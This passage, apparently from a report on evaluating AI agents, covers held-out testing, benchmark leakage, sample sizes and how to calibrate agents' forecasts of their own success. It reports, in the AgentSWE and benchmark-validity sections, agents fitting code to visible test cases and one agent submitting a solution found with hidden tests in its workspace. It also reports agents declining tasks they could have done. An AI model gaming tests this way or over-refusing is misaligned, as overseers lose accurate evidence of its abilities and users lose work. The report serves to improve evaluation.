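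The researchers tested SIREN with 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. On average, the winning prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above a common reference value, depending on the subject and the optimizer. This gap was enough to change conclusions about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. Across 176 comparisons, the winner's score agreed with the reference on that question in 109 cases, while SIREN agreed in 167. But the reference used SIREN's way of weighting prompts, which favors SIREN, so some of the difference reflects that choice rather than error.

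In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (November 2026), Marchenko and Somov calculated how large a gain would appear by chance. They compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments with the original prompt, measuring accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst, such as comments that mention a particular religion or race. The best prompt appeared to gain 1.9 points. They then repeatedly resampled the test comments and adjusted the results so that no prompt was truly better than the original. Even then, the best of the 36 appeared to gain 2.7 points on average, so chance alone would typically produce a larger gain than the one reported.

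The result was different on two other benchmarks. On one that tests whether sentences contradict each other, the best gain was 3.8 points, well above the 1.4 expected by chance. On the other, which uses toxic comments in six languages, the best gain was 3.4 points, which could have been luck. Gains there were measured on whichever language had the lowest accuracy, which understated a real improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, originally the lowest, by 6.1 points, but German then became the lowest, so the reported gain was only 2.4 points.

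Marchenko and Somov took the four prompts that had significantly improved the group that was originally worst and tried them on two other models. None of the gains carried over, and three of the eight tests showed significant losses. A held-out test therefore supports claims only about the model tested.

### Agents that build for the visible examples

Scores fall on new tasks partly because of random error, but also because an agent can fit its work to the examples it sees. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build, extend or improve other AI agents. For the building and extending tasks, each coding agent received written requirements and two example cases, and the researchers tested the finished product on six hidden cases.

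In 11 of the building runs, the product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases at the end of development. These 11 products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One product had the two visible cases written into its code. The researchers designed the hidden cases to test stated requirements that the visible cases did not cover, so much of this gap comes from incomplete products rather than luck in selection.

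The improvement tasks allow a cleaner comparison, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on visible cases and only 1.8 on hidden ones. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built an agent that used keywords to match tasks to prepared procedures for the visible categories. That agent gained 59.4 points on visible cases and lost 15.1 on hidden ones.

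People can still show an agent some examples. In a follow-up on two tasks, giving the coding agents two examples instead of none raised hidden scores by about 30 points. Examples help an agent do the work, but its score on them is weak evidence of how it will do on other cases.

### Recording forecasts before outcomes

Testing an agent's forecasts first requires saving each one before the outcome exists, where the agent cannot change it. The record should include the exact model, harness, prompt and time limit, because the forecast applies only to that combination. It should also state what counts as success. Otherwise, if an agent forecasts an 80% chance of "fixing the problem", the same result could count as a success or a failure depending on who defines the problem afterwards.

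The analysis plan needs the same protection. Marchenko and Somov wrote down 18 predictions before collecting the data for their follow-up studies. Five held, nine failed and four held in part, although they already had a lot of experience with these measurements. For the main prediction about toxic comments in several languages, recalculating the threshold afterwards would have turned a failure into a success, but they kept the original threshold and counted the prediction as a failure.

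### Keeping test tasks separate

The second requirement is that the test tasks play no part in training the agent, selecting a version or recalibrating its forecasts. Checking that the task numbers differ does not ensure this, because tasks with different numbers can have the same text. Hu and Tang found 12 TREC questions in the held-out set whose exact text also appeared among the remaining questions. Removing these questions did not change the conclusions, but a larger overlap could have.

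The agent must also be unable to read the answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a coding task in which an agent found the correct solution and the hidden tests in its workspace, then submitted that solution as its own. The remedy is to run the hidden tests in a separate environment.

The third requirement is to split the tasks by family, which could be all the tasks from one codebase, one customer or one type of report. If half of a codebase's tasks are in the selection set and half in the held-out set, the test measures how well the agent does on a codebase that someone has already tuned it for. To measure how it does on new codebases, testers have to assign each codebase to only one set. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns of a similar problem with time series, where overlapping periods in related series make results look too good.

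Tasks in the same family also tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. The formula for evaluators with correlated errors applies here too. If 350 tasks come in families of 10 and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.2, they provide as much information as 350/2.8 = 125 independent tasks. Testers who ignore the families would overstate the precision of their results.

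### Limiting reuse

The fourth requirement is to use the held-out set as few times as possible. When people make a long series of choices, each based on earlier results from the same data, scores on that data stop being reliable and false discoveries become more common. Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis, and ZayxShawn cites 2015 work on it by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

Suppose a team tests ten equally good versions of an agent on the same 350 held-out tasks and reports the best result. If each version succeeds on 35% of tasks and their random errors are independent, the reported success rate will be about 4 percentage points too high on average. In practice, the versions will often fail the same tasks, which makes the bias smaller. But the team has still used these tasks to choose a version, so it needs new ones to measure the winner's success rate.

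Reading the failures and fixing them has a similar effect, even if nobody compares scores. A larger set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Using a new set for every decision requires a steady supply of tasks with known answers. A practical compromise is to use the selection set freely during development and open the held-out set once, after all choices are final.

### Comparing forecasts with simple rules

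The fifth requirement is to compare the agent with a forecaster who knows almost nothing. For success or failure, that forecaster states the base rate from earlier tasks every time. The comparison gives a skill score like the one for training curves:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the agent}}{\text{Brier score of the base rate}}$$

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers had a Brier score of 0.40, whereas always forecasting the 35% success rate would have scored 0.228. Their skill score was therefore about −0.75, where 0 means doing as well as that constant forecast. This comparison is a little too hard on the reviewers, because nobody knows the benchmark's success rate in advance. A fair test would use the success rate from earlier tasks.

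For forecasts of improvement, the simple rule is to predict no change. Testers should run the original version of the agent on the same held-out tasks as the new one, since its old score on the selection set is not a fair comparison. If the new version is the best of many, they also need to check whether its gain is larger than chance would produce, as Marchenko and Somov did.

### How many tasks are enough

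The last requirement is to report how uncertain the results are. If *p* is the success rate, measuring it to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent tasks. At a success rate of 35%, a margin of 10 points takes 3.84 × 0.2275/0.01 ≈ 87 tasks, and a margin of 5 points takes about 350. Halving the margin always takes four times as many tasks.

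Showing that forecasts are useful for ranking tasks takes more data than detecting severe overconfidence. If the true AUROC were 0.65, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.12 with 87 tasks, so the measured value could easily be close to 0.5, the value expected from random ranking. With 350 tasks, the margin is about 0.06.

Comparing two versions of an agent is most precise when both do the same tasks. If the versions have different outcomes on 20% of 350 tasks, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 4.7 points. With a separate set of 350 tasks for each version, the margin would be about 7 points.

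### Testing forecasts on past events

Waiting for outcomes can take months, so researchers often test forecasters on events that have already happened. The forecaster has to answer as if those events were still in the future. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways information about the outcome can leak into such a test.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher in 2025 uses the question as a test. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question already has an answer can work out that it must be no. This flaw affected at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Researchers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been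 confirmed by the date of the test.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related bias. A company that closed early in 2025 will appear in few later articles, so a test based on those articles will rarely ask about its revenue that autumn. The test will therefore contain too few failed companies.

Search tools can also leak information from after a cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. The results still emphasized American politics, although the date had no such association until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date, and later events had also influenced how the search engine ranked pages.

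A model may also know about events after its published training cutoff. GPT-4o normally behaved as if it knew nothing after October 2023, but when researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month. It may have guessed, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing models only on events that happened at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release.

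Leakage is hard to measure from scores alone. A common check compares a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, made a similar comparison for five models using only questions resolved after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have seen the answers, but four of them did significantly better on the earlier questions and would have failed the check. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, so they can forecast events soon after it better than later ones, even without leakage.

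Even partial leakage can greatly improve a score. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway toward the true outcome, its Brier score falls by 75%. To estimate the effect of leakage, Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at a known cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers.

If an agent forecasts its own work before starting, most of these problems don't arise, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. But the solution to the task may already be public. An agent that remembers the solution from training may correctly forecast success, which is weak evidence of how well it forecasts new work. Testers therefore need tasks whose solutions have not appeared anywhere.

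### Tasks that the agent declines or never finishes

Missing outcomes can make both an agent and its forecasts look better than they are. In some AgentSWE runs, the coding agent never submitted any work, and Wang and colleagues scored those runs as zero. DeepSeek-V4-Flash submitted work on four of the ten tasks that involved extending an existing agent. Its average score was 14.0 over all ten tasks but 35.0 over those four. GPT-5.5 submitted work on all ten and averaged 31.6. Leaving out the runs without submissions would have ranked DeepSeek-V4-Flash above GPT-5.5.

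Evaluation is harder when an agent can decline work, because nobody knows whether it would have succeeded on the tasks it declined. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks and declines those it gives less than a 50% chance of success. It accepts 400 and succeeds on 224 of them, or 56%. If it would have succeeded on 126 of the 600 it declined, its success rate on all 1,000 would be 35%. From the records alone, an evaluator can conclude only that this rate is between 22%, if the agent would have failed every declined task, and 82%, if it would have succeeded on all of them.

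Accepted tasks also provide no evidence about forecasts below 50%. If the agent gave the declined tasks an average forecast of 10%, it was too pessimistic, since its true success rate on them was 21%. Nobody could discover this error from the accepted tasks alone, and the agent would keep declining work it could have done. A correction fitted only to accepted tasks would have no data on low forecasts.

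The solution is to run some declined tasks anyway, chosen at random after the agent has recorded its forecasts. If people choose the ones that look promising, they will overestimate how often declined tasks succeed. Suppose they run 60 of the 600, and 13 succeed. Each of these tasks represents ten declined tasks, so the estimated success rate over all 1,000 is

$$\frac{224 + 10 \times 13}{1000} = 35.4\%$$

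with a margin of about 6 points. This requires only 60 additional runs. Where failure could do harm, people can run the declined tasks in a sandbox, though the agent may behave differently there.

Testers should also decide, before they see the results, how to score runs that crash, time out or stop early. A crash that would leave the customer with nothing in ordinary use should count as a failure. If the testing equipment caused the crash, testers should rerun the task, whatever the agent had forecast.

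### A protocol for 1,000 tasks

A team with 1,000 tasks and a reliable check could group the tasks into families and randomly assign whole families to three sets, one of which is sealed and kept by someone outside the team. The results in this example are invented.

| Tasks | Purpose | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 for selection | Compare versions of the agent and choose one | Original version succeeds on 30.0%, chosen version on 38.5% |
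| 250 for recalibration | Fit a correction to the chosen version's forecasts | Average forecast 73%, success rate 35.2% |
| 350 sealed | Measure the final agent and its corrected forecasts once | Original version succeeds on 30.0%, chosen version on 34.0%; average corrected forecast 35% |

**Selection.** The team can run these 400 tasks as often as it likes, read the failures and try new prompts. Once it chooses a version, it freezes the model, harness and instructions. The apparent 8.5-point gain is now the forecast to test, and it is probably too high.

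**Recalibration.** The frozen agent forecasts its chance of success on each of the 250 tasks and then attempts them all. The team fits a Platt curve to the forecasts and results, then freezes the curve too. The team cannot use the selection tasks for the fit, because the chosen version's success rate on them was partly luck and the curve would be fitted to an inflated rate.

In the sealed test, the agent forecasts each of the 350 tasks, and the team saves both the original and the corrected forecast. The agent also states which tasks it would decline, but attempts them all. The original version of the agent attempts the same tasks for comparison, and an independent check scores the results.

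The original forecasts were about 39 points too high, far beyond the 5-point margin for the success rate. The corrected forecasts were 1 point too high, which is consistent with no bias. This is strong evidence that the correction fixed the average level of the forecasts.

The evidence that agents can tell easy tasks from hard ones is weaker. Always forecasting 35.2%, the success rate on the recalibration tasks, would give a Brier score of 0.225 on the sealed tasks. If the corrected forecasts scored 0.215, they would improve on that by 0.01. But if they typically differed from 35.2% by about 10 percentage points, the margin of error on the improvement would also be about 0.01, so the improvement could be due to chance.

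The chosen version gained 4.0 points over the original, less than half of what the selection tasks had suggested. If the two versions had different outcomes on 20% of the tasks, the margin of error is about 4.7 points, so the team cannot rule out that the chosen version is no better. The team would need about 1,900 tasks to reduce the margin to 2 points. These margins assume that tasks are independent and would be wider if tasks in the same family tended to succeed or fail together.

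If the team adjusts the agent after seeing these results, the 350 tasks will no longer be held out, and the adjusted version will need a new sealed set. Once the agent is in use, the team should keep scoring a random sample of its work, including some declined tasks.

### Longer tasks, changed conditions and rare failures

A sealed test supports conclusions only about tasks like those in it. If every task takes less than two hours, the results don't show how well the agent forecasts a week-long project, where small errors compound. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and the agent forecasts 93% for each. That 3-point error is about the smallest that a test of 350 tasks could detect at that success rate. Over all ten stages, the forecasts imply a 48% chance of completing the project, when the actual chance is 35%.

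The results may also stop applying when the model, harness or type of work changes. In AgentSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 in one harness and 42.8 in another on the task of building a program to translate scientific papers. Some of that difference may be chance, because each figure comes from a single run and scores can vary widely between runs. On another task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts under the same conditions. After any major change, a new test with about 90 tasks would detect a large shift in the success rate but not a small one.

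Measuring rare failures takes far more tasks. If an agent deletes no important data in 350 tasks, the true rate of such deletions could still be as high as about 1 in 120 at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without an incident. Even a test that long would not cover situations missing from it, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file or an unusual failure in the agent's tools.
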